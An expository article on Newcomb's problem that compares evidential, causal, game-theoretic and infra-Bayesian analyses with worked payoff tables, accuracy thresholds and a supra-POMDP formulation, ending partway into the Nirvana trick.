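# Newcomb-type problems in Bayesian, game-theoretic and infra-Bayesian decision theory

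## Newcomb's problem and three ways to analyse it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever you take. A predictor has already forecast your choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. You know these rules, that the predictor is usually right, and that nobody can change the contents of the boxes now.

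| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A Newcomb-type problem is a decision in which someone or something has forecast what you will do, and the payoff of each choice depends on that forecast.

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem around 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend, Martin Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick called it the most consequential party he had attended. His 1969 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* introduced the problem to philosophers. He reported that nearly everyone found the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it was. Nozick favoured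 taking both boxes, though Newcomb would have taken only one.

People have remained split between taking one box and taking two. Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, and the following year his *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. By contrast, more professional philosophers chose two boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%) in a 2020 survey reported in Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*.

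### Dominance against expected utility

The case for two-boxing rests on dominance, the principle that if one option is better than another in every possible state of the world, you should take it. In each column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The case for one-boxing rests on expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People who one-box nearly always get the million, while people who two-box rarely do, and you have no evident reason to think you are an exception.

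Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace the conflict to two ways of dividing up the possible states. If the states are "the predictor forecast one box" and "the predictor forecast two", two-boxing dominates. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither option dominates, and the high probability that the predictor is right favours one-boxing. Both divisions describe the same situation, so choosing between them requires a further rule. An obvious candidate is that dominance applies only when the probabilities of the states do not vary with your act, which would rule out the dominance argument here.

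Nozick rejected this rule with an example. A man knows that his father was one of two people, one of whom carried a gene that causes both a taste for scholarship and a fatal disease in the mid-thirties. The man would enjoy an academic career more than baseball, but he reasons that choosing baseball would make it less likely that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career is evidence about who the father was but does not influence it. He concluded that dominance fails only when acts influence the states.

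A weakness of the example is that a man who would prefer to be an academic already gets the evidence from that preference, before he chooses anything. Nozick also granted that resemblance to a clear case is not enough to settle an unclear one. He said that whoever offers the parallel has to explain why Newcomb's problem feels harder, and he required the same of one-boxers who compared the problem to one in which you move first and in the open.

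### The three frameworks

A Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over everything it is uncertain about, updates it on evidence, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Nozick's distinction between evidence and influence divides Bayesians into two camps. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your doing it, so the act counts as evidence about what the predictor did. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. A follower of EDT one-boxes if the predictor is accurate enough, while a follower of CDT two-boxes however accurate the predictor is.

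A game theorist must first decide whether the predictor is a player. Players have preferences and choose strategies, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no stated preferences and fills the box by rule. One option is to treat the predictor as a fixed response to your strategy. The other is to give the predictor preferences, such as a preference for being right, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If you and the predictor choose independently, the only equilibrium is for you to two-box and for the predictor to expect it. The commitment (or Stackelberg) solution is the best strategy for a player whose strategy is fixed and known before the other player responds. Here it is one-boxing. A more cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. In the table above, that option is two-boxing, whose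 worst result is $1,000, compared with $0 for one-boxing.

So the answer depends on how the forecast and the choice are related, and Wolpert and Benford, in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010), argue that the story never specifies this. On one reading, the predictor's method fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and you control only the choice. This favours one-boxing if the method is accurate enough. On the other, you and the predictor set your probabilities independently, which always favours two-boxing. No single game fits both readings. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that the independent reading ignores the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A forecast can be statistically dependent on your choice without being caused by it, and CDT was designed for that case. This seems right to me as a reading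 of Nozick's story, but it leaves open whether statistical or causal dependence should guide the choice.

The infra-Bayesian framework starts from a different concern, that an agent may have no sound basis for choosing a single distribution. For example, an urn may hold 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. A Bayesian assigns some probability to drawing red. An agent who declines to assign any has Knightian uncertainty, and can represent it by the set of all distributions that the evidence allows. If the agent learns that at most 25 balls are red, it keeps every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4. Such a set is called a credal set if it is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its own limits and all mixtures of its members.

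In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism to handle failures of realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting rule as maximin. The agent averages where it has probabilities and assumes the least favourable case where it does not. Infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT) applies this rule to whole policies. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over a set of admissible models, and those models may depend on the policy.

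### Acts and policies

An act is what you do on one occasion, such as taking both boxes. A policy is a rule that gives your act, or the probability of each act, for every possible observation. In Newcomb's problem you observe nothing informative before choosing, so a policy is a single number, the probability *p* that you one-box.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, show how the two can diverge with an example from traffic. Suppose a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers cannot tell which. Careful days have fewer accidents, which seems worth the slower trips. Now suppose a whole fleet drives carefully every day and everyone knows it. Other drivers start to cut in, trips take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the value of careful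 acts under a mixed policy, which is a poor guide to the value of a policy of always driving carefully.

Newcomb's problem has the same feature. If the agent's policy is held fixed, and with it the predictor's behaviour, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. But policies that are more likely to one-box do better, because the box is full more often. Accordingly, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, say that EDT and choosing a policy in advance both favour one-boxing, while CDT favours two-boxing. EDT and choosing a policy in advance disagree in some other Newcomb-type problems.

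### What the predictor learns from a coin-flipper

Suppose you toss a fair coin to decide, one-boxing on heads and two-boxing on tails. The forum post *How to formalize predictors* distinguishes three things a predictor might learn about you.

The predictor might learn only the probabilities of your policy, here 50:50. Newcomb's rule for filling the box does not cover this case, and your payoff depends on how the rule is extended. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, a restriction that Neal finds as unmotivated as a penalty for using logarithms while deliberating. Under a laxer rule, the predictor fills the box unless you are certain to two-box. You then have no best policy. As *p*, your probability of one-boxing, shrinks towards zero, your average payoff climbs towards $1,001,000, but at zero it drops to $1,000. Bell and colleagues show that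 a best policy always exists when payoffs vary continuously with the policy, a condition that the jump at zero violates.

Alternatively, the predictor might sample independently from your policy, as if tossing a second coin with the same odds, and use the result as its forecast. A predictor with access to a program's source code could do this by running the program, even when computing its exact probabilities is infeasible. Or the predictor might foresee the act you actually take, which requires foreseeing how your coin lands as well as how you think.

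| What the predictor learns | What the coin-flipper can receive | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities; box empty for randomisers | $0 or $1,000 | $500 |
| Probabilities; box full unless two-boxing is certain | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,500 |
| An independent draw | any of the four payoffs, equally often | $500,500 |
| The realised act | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $500,500 |

The last two averages are equal, but the problems differ. With an independent draw, the predictor is right half the time, and your coin's result is no evidence about the box, which is full with probability 1/2 either way. With a foreseen act, the predictor is always right, so the box is full whenever the coin lands heads. The averages also differ if the payoffs are changed so that you win a prize only when your act differs from the forecast. A coin-flipper then wins half the time against an independent draw and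 never wins against a predictor that foresees the act.

You cannot tell which version of the problem you face from the predictor's accuracy alone. Neal imagines a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart and forecasts each group's likelier act is right 80% of the time. But someone who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one-boxing, so the box is full whatever they end up doing. Most versions avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee.

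### Three senses of "the correct answer"

The correct answer might mean the best act given the facts as they stand. The box is already full or empty, and two-boxing adds $1,000 either way, so two-boxing is correct in this sense. The correct answer might instead mean the best policy to have when the predictor examines you, in which case one-boxing is correct. These answers are compatible, and many two-boxers accept both. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* summarises their argument, which grants that the predictor rewards a certain disposition but denies that this gives anyone a reason to leave $1,000 behind. Nozick made a similar point to readers who thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. He said that a two-boxer expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best. People still disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should identify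 the best act or the best policy.

A third way to analyse the problem is to have an agent play many rounds and adjust to its results. The usual measure is regret, the shortfall of the agent's total reward from a stated benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can reverse which strategy has lower regret. Suppose the predictor is always right. An agent that always one-boxes earns $1,000 a round less than the best act would have earned given the forecasts actually made. An agent that always two-boxes earns $999,000 a round less than the best policy would have earned with the predictor responding to that policy.

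Learners also differ in which act they converge to. Bell and colleagues study learners that keep a running estimate of each act's reward and increasingly favour the act with the higher estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, where the forecast behaves like an independent draw, such a learner that keeps trying both acts can converge only to two-boxing. By contrast, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* derives that a learner with the right infra-Bayesian model among its hypotheses must converge to one-boxing to have low regret against the best policy.

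### Correlated and adversarial predictors

A predictor is correlated with you when the probability of each forecast varies with your act or your policy. The correlation might come from a brain scan, a simulation or statistics about people like you. It doesn't imply a motive, and Newcomb's predictor gains nothing from your loss. A predictor is adversarial when it picks its response to lower your payoff. Wolpert and Benford note that much of the literature treats the problem as a game against such a predictor, for example by making the predictor's utility the negative of yours.

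A predictor can be correlated with you without being adversarial, or the reverse. A hostile predictor who cares only about your payoff could forecast two-boxing every time and leave the opaque box empty. The forecast would then carry no information about you, and two-boxing would be best under both EDT and CDT. If your opponent at rock-paper-scissors knows your policy, they are both correlated with you and adversarial, and your best policy is to play the three moves with equal probability. Maximin evaluation blurs the distinction because an agent that prepares for the least favourable admissible model behaves as if it had an adversary even when it has none.

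## A predictor of known accuracy

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, you choose once, and all you know about the predictor's skill is its accuracy *R*. A fraction *R* of the people who take only the opaque box find it full, and the same fraction of those who take both boxes find the opaque one empty.

### What EDT and CDT calculate

EDT weights each payoff by its probability given your act. If you one-box, the opaque box is full with probability *R*. If you two-box, you are sure of $1,000 and get the million only if the predictor made a mistake. The expected values are therefore:

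V(one-box) = *R* × $1,000,000

V(two-box) = $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000

At *R* = 0.9 these come to $900,000 and $101,000, so EDT one-boxes. One-boxing has the higher value whenever 2*R* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, or *R* > 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance because the large prize is 1,000 times the small one. If it were only ten times the small one, *R* would have to exceed 0.55.

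The predictor need not be equally good at identifying one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT one-boxes if the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

CDT uses a single probability *q* that the box is full, whichever act you are considering, because neither act can fill or empty it:

U(one-box) = *q* × $1,000,000

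U(two-box) = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every *q*. The accuracy *R* does not appear in the comparison, so CDT two-boxes however good the predictor is.

| Accuracy *R* | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing | CDT's margin for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
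| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

*R* does affect *q*. If *R* is 0.9 and you are 99% sure that you will two-box, then *q* is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.108. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $108,000 and two-boxing $109,000, so you take both boxes even though you expect the opaque one to be empty.

Nozick thought that people would disagree only if *R* were very close to 1, and presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and describes an experiment that the psychologists Shafir and Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choice from their earlier answers. Supposedly, 92% of those who took only the opaque box had found 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. The other box held 20 points. At those stakes EDT recommends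 taking one box if the gap between the two rates exceeds 0.08, and the claimed gap was 0.75. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box. But the program did not exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do after careful thought about a million.

### When the accuracy applies to you

EDT's calculation borrows a frequency. *R* describes participants in general, but you are one participant who knows a good deal about yourself, and the probability you need is conditional on all of it. Neal therefore makes it a condition of the problem that nothing you know should change your probability that the predictor is right, given either act:

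P(correct | one-box and *B*) = P(correct | two-box and *B*) = *R*

Here *B* is everything you know, including private facts and how your deliberation has gone so far. The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a similar distinction between beliefs about a randomly selected participant ("Type-A") and beliefs about the particular person deciding ("Type-B"). Only beliefs about yourself should guide your decision.

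The condition can easily fail. Suppose that half of all participants grew up in cities and half in the country, and that 90% of the city people one-box but only 10% of the country people do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for city people and two-boxing for everyone else. It is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, so *R* is 0.9. If you know this rule and grew up in the country, you know that the box is empty, so EDT values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000. If you grew up in a city, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. EDT two-boxes either way, because your act is no longer evidence about what is in the box. If the groups depended instead on a gene you had never been tested for, your act would again be evidence of your group, and EDT would one-box.

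Even if you don't know the predictor's rule, you can also doubt that its overall accuracy applies to you. At 90% accuracy, you might suspect that you belong to an unusual minority that the predictor gets wrong. Neal points out that this is much harder to believe at 99.99%.

Eells thought that self-knowledge could remove the correlation in Newcomb's problem generally. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with an imaginary tickle in your little finger that occurs only if the box is full. Once you have checked for the tickle, your act tells you nothing more about the box, and EDT agrees with CDT. Real agents get no such tickle, but Eells argued that a rational person acts on her beliefs and desires, so whatever the predictor detected must influence her through them. If she knows what they are, she has a "metatickle", and her act gives her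 no further evidence about the box. Eells therefore held, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, that the evidential principle recommends the same act as dominance and CDT. His defence assumed that an act and a forecast are independent given their common cause. Eells and Sober later dropped that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a gap in the metatickle argument by modelling deliberation as a process. In his model, your probability of choosing an act rises while that act has the higher EDT value. As you become surer of either act, you learn more about your own attitudes, and the difference that your act makes to the probability of a full box shrinks towards zero. If you start out undecided, that difference is large, so you drift towards one-boxing, which makes it smaller. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts have equal EDT value, and you stay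 there, nearly but not completely sure that you will one-box.

Huttegger answers that a sophisticated deliberator has no reason to stop at a tie. If you go on examining your attitudes, the correlation keeps shrinking until two-boxing has the higher expected utility, and you end up taking both boxes. He allows that EDT still conflicts with CDT for people who expect not to be fully effective as agents. That exception seems important because if something sways your choice without passing through any belief or desire you could notice, the predictor can use it and you cannot correct for it. Neal's condition stipulates that some such correlation remains given everything you know, and when it does, EDT one-boxes.

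### The predictor as a player

A game theorist can give the predictor a motive. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Each cell shows your payoff and then the predictor's:

| | Forecasts one-boxing | Forecasts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000; 1 | $0; 0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000; 0 | $1,000; 1 |

If you and the predictor move without seeing each other's choices, two-boxing is your dominant strategy, so you two-box in every equilibrium. The predictor's best response is to predict two-boxing, which leaves you with $1,000.

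If your strategy is fixed and known before the predictor moves, committing to one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and committing to two-boxing brings $1,000. You can do slightly better by committing to a probability. The predictor will forecast your more likely act, so if you one-box with a probability just above 1/2, the box is certain to be full and you still collect the extra $1,000 nearly half the time. Your average payoff then approaches $1,000,500. Under Nozick's rule, the box stays empty for anyone who randomises, so one-boxing is the commitment solution.

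With outright choices, the predictor is always right in both games, so you could not tell from a perfect record which one you were in. EDT takes *R* as given, whereas in a game *R* follows from what the players do. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) criticises earlier game-theoretic treatments for fixing the accuracy in advance, because the fixed value usually contradicts the equilibrium they propose.

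### Two Bayes nets

Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* presents two readings of the story as Bayes nets, diagrams that break a joint probability distribution into one distribution for each variable, given the variables that feed into it. "Fearful", who takes one box, assumes that the forecast depends on your choice, while "Realist", who takes both, assumes that you and the predictor each set your own probabilities independently.

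These assumptions clash for any predictor more accurate than a coin flip. If the forecast is right with probability *R* whichever act you choose, then a forecast of two-boxing has probability *R* when you two-box and 1 − *R* when you one-box. Independence requires these probabilities to be equal, which happens only at *R* = 1/2. The only exception is when you are certain of your act, because the forecast can't correlate with an act that doesn't vary. Wolpert and Benford infer that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, since 0.51 produces the same contradiction as 1. They add that their analysis doesn't depend on time, and would be the same if the predictor made its "forecast" after you chose, or even watched you choose.

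Neal's objection that Realist's net discards the predictor's skill is strong because a two-boxer does not need that net. If *R* is 0.9 and you are evenly undecided, you can accept all of Fearful's probabilities, including the 0.9, and calculate from them that the overall probability of the box being full is 0.5. CDT then uses 0.5 for both acts because neither act influences the contents. So EDT and CDT can share the same joint distribution and disagree about which of its probabilities should guide the choice.

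The point about time also seems to count against Wolpert and Benford. If the predictor filled the box after watching you choose, your choice would cause the contents and CDT would recommend one-boxing. Two-boxers rely on the fact that in Newcomb's problem the box is already filled when you choose, and an analysis that treats the two cases alike leaves that fact out.

### Doubt about who moves last

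Weber keeps the order of moves in the model but makes you unsure of it. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and you choose without seeing which. Then, with probability *s*, which represents your belief, the predictor observes your strategy and can change the contents. The predictor's payoff is −1 if the final contents don't fit your strategy and 0 otherwise.

Weber solves the game backwards. A predictor who gets the last move fills the box only if you are certain to one-box. Compared with one-boxing, two-boxing therefore gains you $1,000 for sure and costs you $1,000,000 with probability *s*. You one-box if *s* is at least 0.001. The predictor knows *s*, works out your choice at the start and fills the box only if you will one-box, so it is always right in equilibrium. You get $1,000,000 if *s* is above the threshold and $1,000 if it is below.

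These results assume that you are risk-neutral. Risk aversion changes the threshold but not the structure. If you are risk-seeking, there is a middle range of *s* in which every pure-strategy equilibrium requires the predictor to make a threat that it would not carry out. Weber also considers a predictor that cannot observe *s*. If *s* is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across the population, a predictor that assumes everyone will one-box is right 99.9% of the time, which is about the accuracy usually assumed in Newcomb's problem.

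In the standard problem, nobody can change the contents, so *s* is 0 and Weber's agent two-boxes. The model therefore doesn't change CDT's answer to the problem as stated, but it shows how little doubt about the rules would make one-boxing right on purely causal grounds. Someone who is 99.8% sure that the box is sealed should still one-box. Some of the appeal of one-boxing may come from such doubts.

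### "Why ain'cha rich?"

With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers get $900,000 on average and two-boxers get $101,000. Everyone can work this out before choosing. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), call this the best-known argument for EDT.

David Lewis gave the standard causalist reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never could choose whether to have a million, because the money was already there or already missing. They are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". One-boxers mostly choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers mostly choose between $0 and $1,000. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer complains that the comparison is unfair because more money was in front of her rival.

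The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with a dinner party. The host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The CDT guests eat better, but that is not evidence for either theory. A fair test would compare people who face the same choice, and in that comparison two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

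The reply would be more convincing if a predictor could just as well make EDT's followers poor. Lewis tried to construct such a case. Suppose a predictor announces that it will fill the box only for people it forecasts will make the choice EDT calls irrational, whichever that is. Let the gap be the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing.

- If the gap is below 0.001, one-boxing is the irrational choice by EDT's standard, so the predictor rewards it. But then the gap is close to 1.
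- If the gap is above 0.001, two-boxing is the irrational choice and the predictor rewards that. But then the gap is close to −1.
- If the gap is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the box is always empty. But then the gap is 0.

It is contradictory to suppose that followers of EDT expect, when they choose, that the predictor has reserved the riches for the act EDT calls irrational. By announcing a large enough reward for an act, the predictor makes that act rational by EDT's standard. Followers of EDT can therefore lose out in this way only by surprise. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently deny it. *Richness and rationality* (Bales 2018) also ends in deadlock.

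Others have looked for other problems in which the taunt works against EDT. Frank Arntzenius proposed one, which Ahmed and Price reject as subtly incoherent. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions. He accepts the causalist reply for Newcomb's problem on that basis, but offers a new case in which he thinks the taunt works against EDT.

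Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests that the two sides are running different experiments. If you vary the act and hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, two-boxing always adds $1,000. If you vary the decision theory people follow before the predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million. Both results are correct. The taunt is persuasive to the extent that you think the experiment should test decision theories rather than single acts.

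### Scoring decision theories

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on both sides say which theory does better without defining "doing well". He takes the standpoint of a policy-maker and proposes scoring a decision theory by the average payoff that would result if some intervention, such as education, made the whole population follow it.

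He assumes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is accurate enough for EDT to one-box. If the policy-maker switches the population from EDT to CDT, everyone gains the $1,000 in the transparent box, but the predictor may become more likely to forecast two-boxing. If that probability rises by Δ, each person loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT scores higher if Δ is below 0.001 and EDT scores higher if it is above.

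Knowing a predictor's accuracy, *R*, is not enough to rank the theories by this measure, because Δ depends on whether the forecasts would change if people decided differently. A predictor that relies only on age, sex and place of birth might be right 90% of the time in the present population. Converting everyone to EDT would not change those facts, so the forecasts would stay the same, Δ would be 0, and CDT would score $1,000 higher. A predictor that reads eye movements or brain activity might detect the conversion. If its forecasts changed to match perfectly, Δ would be 1, and EDT would score $1,000,000 against CDT's $1,000.

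Sjölander proves that CDT never scores below EDT if agents' beliefs are correct and a decision theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. He also finds that a theory that randomises can beat both. For example, if the chance of a two-boxing forecast is the square of your probability of two-boxing, the best policy is to two-box with probability 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always one-boxing.

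A policy-maker who has schools teach EDT can influence the predictions, because she changes people before the predictor examines them. You have no such influence when you are standing in front of the boxes, so a two-boxer can agree that schools should teach EDT and still take both boxes.

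## The same two boxes in infra-Bayesian terms

Infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT) also one-boxes if the predictor is accurate enough, with the same threshold as EDT. The agent starts without assigning probabilities to the predictor's forecast. It discards every combination of forecast and act that contradicts the rules of the problem, then compares policies by their worst remaining result. The calculation needs two extensions of ordinary probability: sets of distributions, and distributions whose probabilities sum to less than one.

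### From a number to an interval

With only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy gave the example of an interval from 0.3 to 0.45. That interval could represent your belief about the probability that your train will be late rather than on time. With more outcomes, a credal set is a solid region in the space of distributions.

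Infra-Bayesian work often measures results by loss, on a scale from 0 for the best possible result to 1 for the worst. Suppose your loss is 1 if the train is late and 0.2 if it is punctual. Your expected loss is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 if the probability of a late train is 0.3, and 0.56 if it is 0.45. The expected loss of the whole set is the largest value that any member gives, here 0.56. You choose the policy that minimizes this value, which is the maximin rule expressed in losses.

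A credal set has to be closed so that a largest expected loss exists. Convexity doesn't affect the choice, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between the expected losses of the distributions being mixed.

Kosoy argued on AXRP that predictors are one reason to use credal sets. If something in your environment can predict you, you cannot fully predict it, because you would then know its forecast of your choice and could do the opposite. So none of your hypotheses can describe the environment completely. A credal set lets you state one property of the environment and leave the rest open. Her example was an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others may follow any pattern, even one that no computer could generate. A Bayesian can also believe that every second bit is 0, but must assign probabilities to the other bits.

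The argument doesn't cover every predictor. If a predictor looks only at where you grew up, you can model it completely and know its forecast without paradox, because the forecast doesn't depend on your choice. Kosoy had in mind a predictor that can simulate you. You may know that its forecast matches your policy without knowing anything about how the predictor works.

### Probability that goes missing

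An ordinary probability distribution gives outcomes probabilities that add up to 1. This is a problem when a model assumes that you do one thing and you actually do another, because the model contains no outcome for that case. Infra-Bayesianism handles this with contributions, which give each outcome a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. If the total is less than 1, the shortfall represents the probability of a contradiction.

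For example, suppose one model of your morning includes a fair coin toss. On heads, your train is late, and on tails, you drive to work. You are standing on the platform, which contradicts the tails branch, so that branch's probability disappears. That leaves 0.5 for a late train and 0 for a punctual one. With losses of 1 for a late train and 0.2 for a punctual one, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.5. A Bayesian who conditioned on your being on the platform would scale the remaining 0.5 up to 1 and get a loss of 1. A contribution is not rescaled, so the missing half adds no loss, just as if it had led to the best possible result.

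A supracontribution is a set of contributions that meets four conditions:

- It contains the zero contribution, which gives 0 to every outcome.
- It is closed.
- It is convex.
- If it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one, meaning any that gives no outcome a higher number.

The expected loss of a supracontribution is again the largest expected loss among its members. One example is the smallest supracontribution that contains both the distribution (0.3, 0.7) and the contribution (0.5, 0), where the first number is for a late train and the second for a punctual one. Their expected losses are 0.44 and 0.5, so the expected loss of the set is 0.5, which comes from the member missing half its probability. If the losses are swapped, so that a punctual train has a loss of 1 and a late one 0.2, the expected losses become 0.76 and 0.1, and the full distribution is the worst case.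 An incomplete contribution can therefore be the worst case, but only if the outcomes it still covers are bad enough to make up for the missing probability.

Adding the smaller contributions and the mixtures never changes the worst-case expected loss. Removing probability cannot increase an expected loss when no loss is negative, and a mixture's expected loss cannot exceed that of its worse ingredient. Once they are added, two sets that give the same worst-case expected loss in every decision count as the same belief. A credal set becomes a supracontribution when you add all the smaller contributions.

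You can also read a supracontribution as a fuzzy set of distributions. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest fraction of it that the set contains. In the train example, "certainly late" has degree 0.5, because the set contains (0.5, 0) and nothing in it gives lateness more than 0.5.

### A decision process that records the forecast

Researchers in reinforcement learning often model an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment has a hidden state, each act moves it to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent sees only an observation. A supra-POMDP uses supracontributions in place of the fixed probabilities. To represent a Newcomb-type problem, its hidden state records the policy that the predictor expects and everything the agent has observed so far. A round then goes as follows:

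1. At the start, the recorded policy could be any policy, and the agent has no probabilities over the possibilities.
2. If the agent's act agrees with the recorded policy, the record stays the same and the rules of the problem give the probabilities of the next observation.
3. If the act disagrees with the recorded policy, the only contribution available is the zero contribution. All the probability disappears and the process stops.
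4. At the end of the round, the recorded policy becomes open again, so the agent can play any number of rounds.

A copolicy is a rule that picks one permitted contribution at every step. Your policy's expected loss is its loss against the worst copolicy.

In Newcomb's problem you observe nothing before choosing, so there are two deterministic policies and four combinations of forecast and action. We assume the predictor is perfect and assign a loss of 0 to $1,000,000 and a loss of 1 to $1,000.

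| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 with probability 1; loss 0 | no probability; loss 0 | 0 |
| You two-box | no probability; loss 0 | $1,000 with probability 1; loss 1 | 1 |

One-boxing has an expected loss of 0 and two-boxing a loss of 1, so you one-box. The payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0 never occur, because each would require a wrong forecast.

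In the first row, the contradictory pair ties with the real one only because this scale gives $1,000,000 a loss of 0. If $1,001,000 has a loss of 0 and $0 a loss of 1 instead, then $1,000,000 has a loss of about 0.001 and $1,000 a loss of about 0.999. The contradictory pairs still have a loss of 0, so the pair in which the forecast is right is now strictly the worst case in each row.

The agent also has to consider mixtures of forecasts. On the first scale, suppose the starting contribution gives 0.3 to a forecast of one-boxing and 0.7 to a forecast of two-boxing. If the agent two-boxes, the 0.3 disappears and the remaining 0.7 gives a loss of 0.7, which is less than the loss of 1 when all the probability is on a forecast of two-boxing. The worst case is always the forecast that matches the agent's policy, because any probability on the other forecast disappears. The process therefore gives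 the same results as an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one.

Modelling an imperfect predictor requires only a small change. The state records the policy the predictor examined, and the rules for filling the box account for the predictor's mistakes. With an accuracy of 0.9, the box is full with probability 0.9 if the recorded policy is one-boxing and 0.1 if it is two-boxing. Departing from the recorded policy is still a contradiction, but a mistaken forecast is not. On the stretched scale, one-boxing has an expected loss of about 0.101 and two-boxing about 0.899. These correspond to average payoffs of $900,000 and $101,000, as in EDT, so the threshold accuracy is again 0.5005.

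### The Nirvana trick

When Diffractor and Kosoy first presented infra-Bayesianism in 2020, they dealt with contradictions differently. Their basic environments could respond to what you did but not to your policy. To represent a predictor, they built a separate environment for each policy it might expect and wrote that policy into the environment. If you ever departed from the written policy, you went to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward. In dollars, Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

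| | Environment expects one-boxing | Environment expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| You two-box | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

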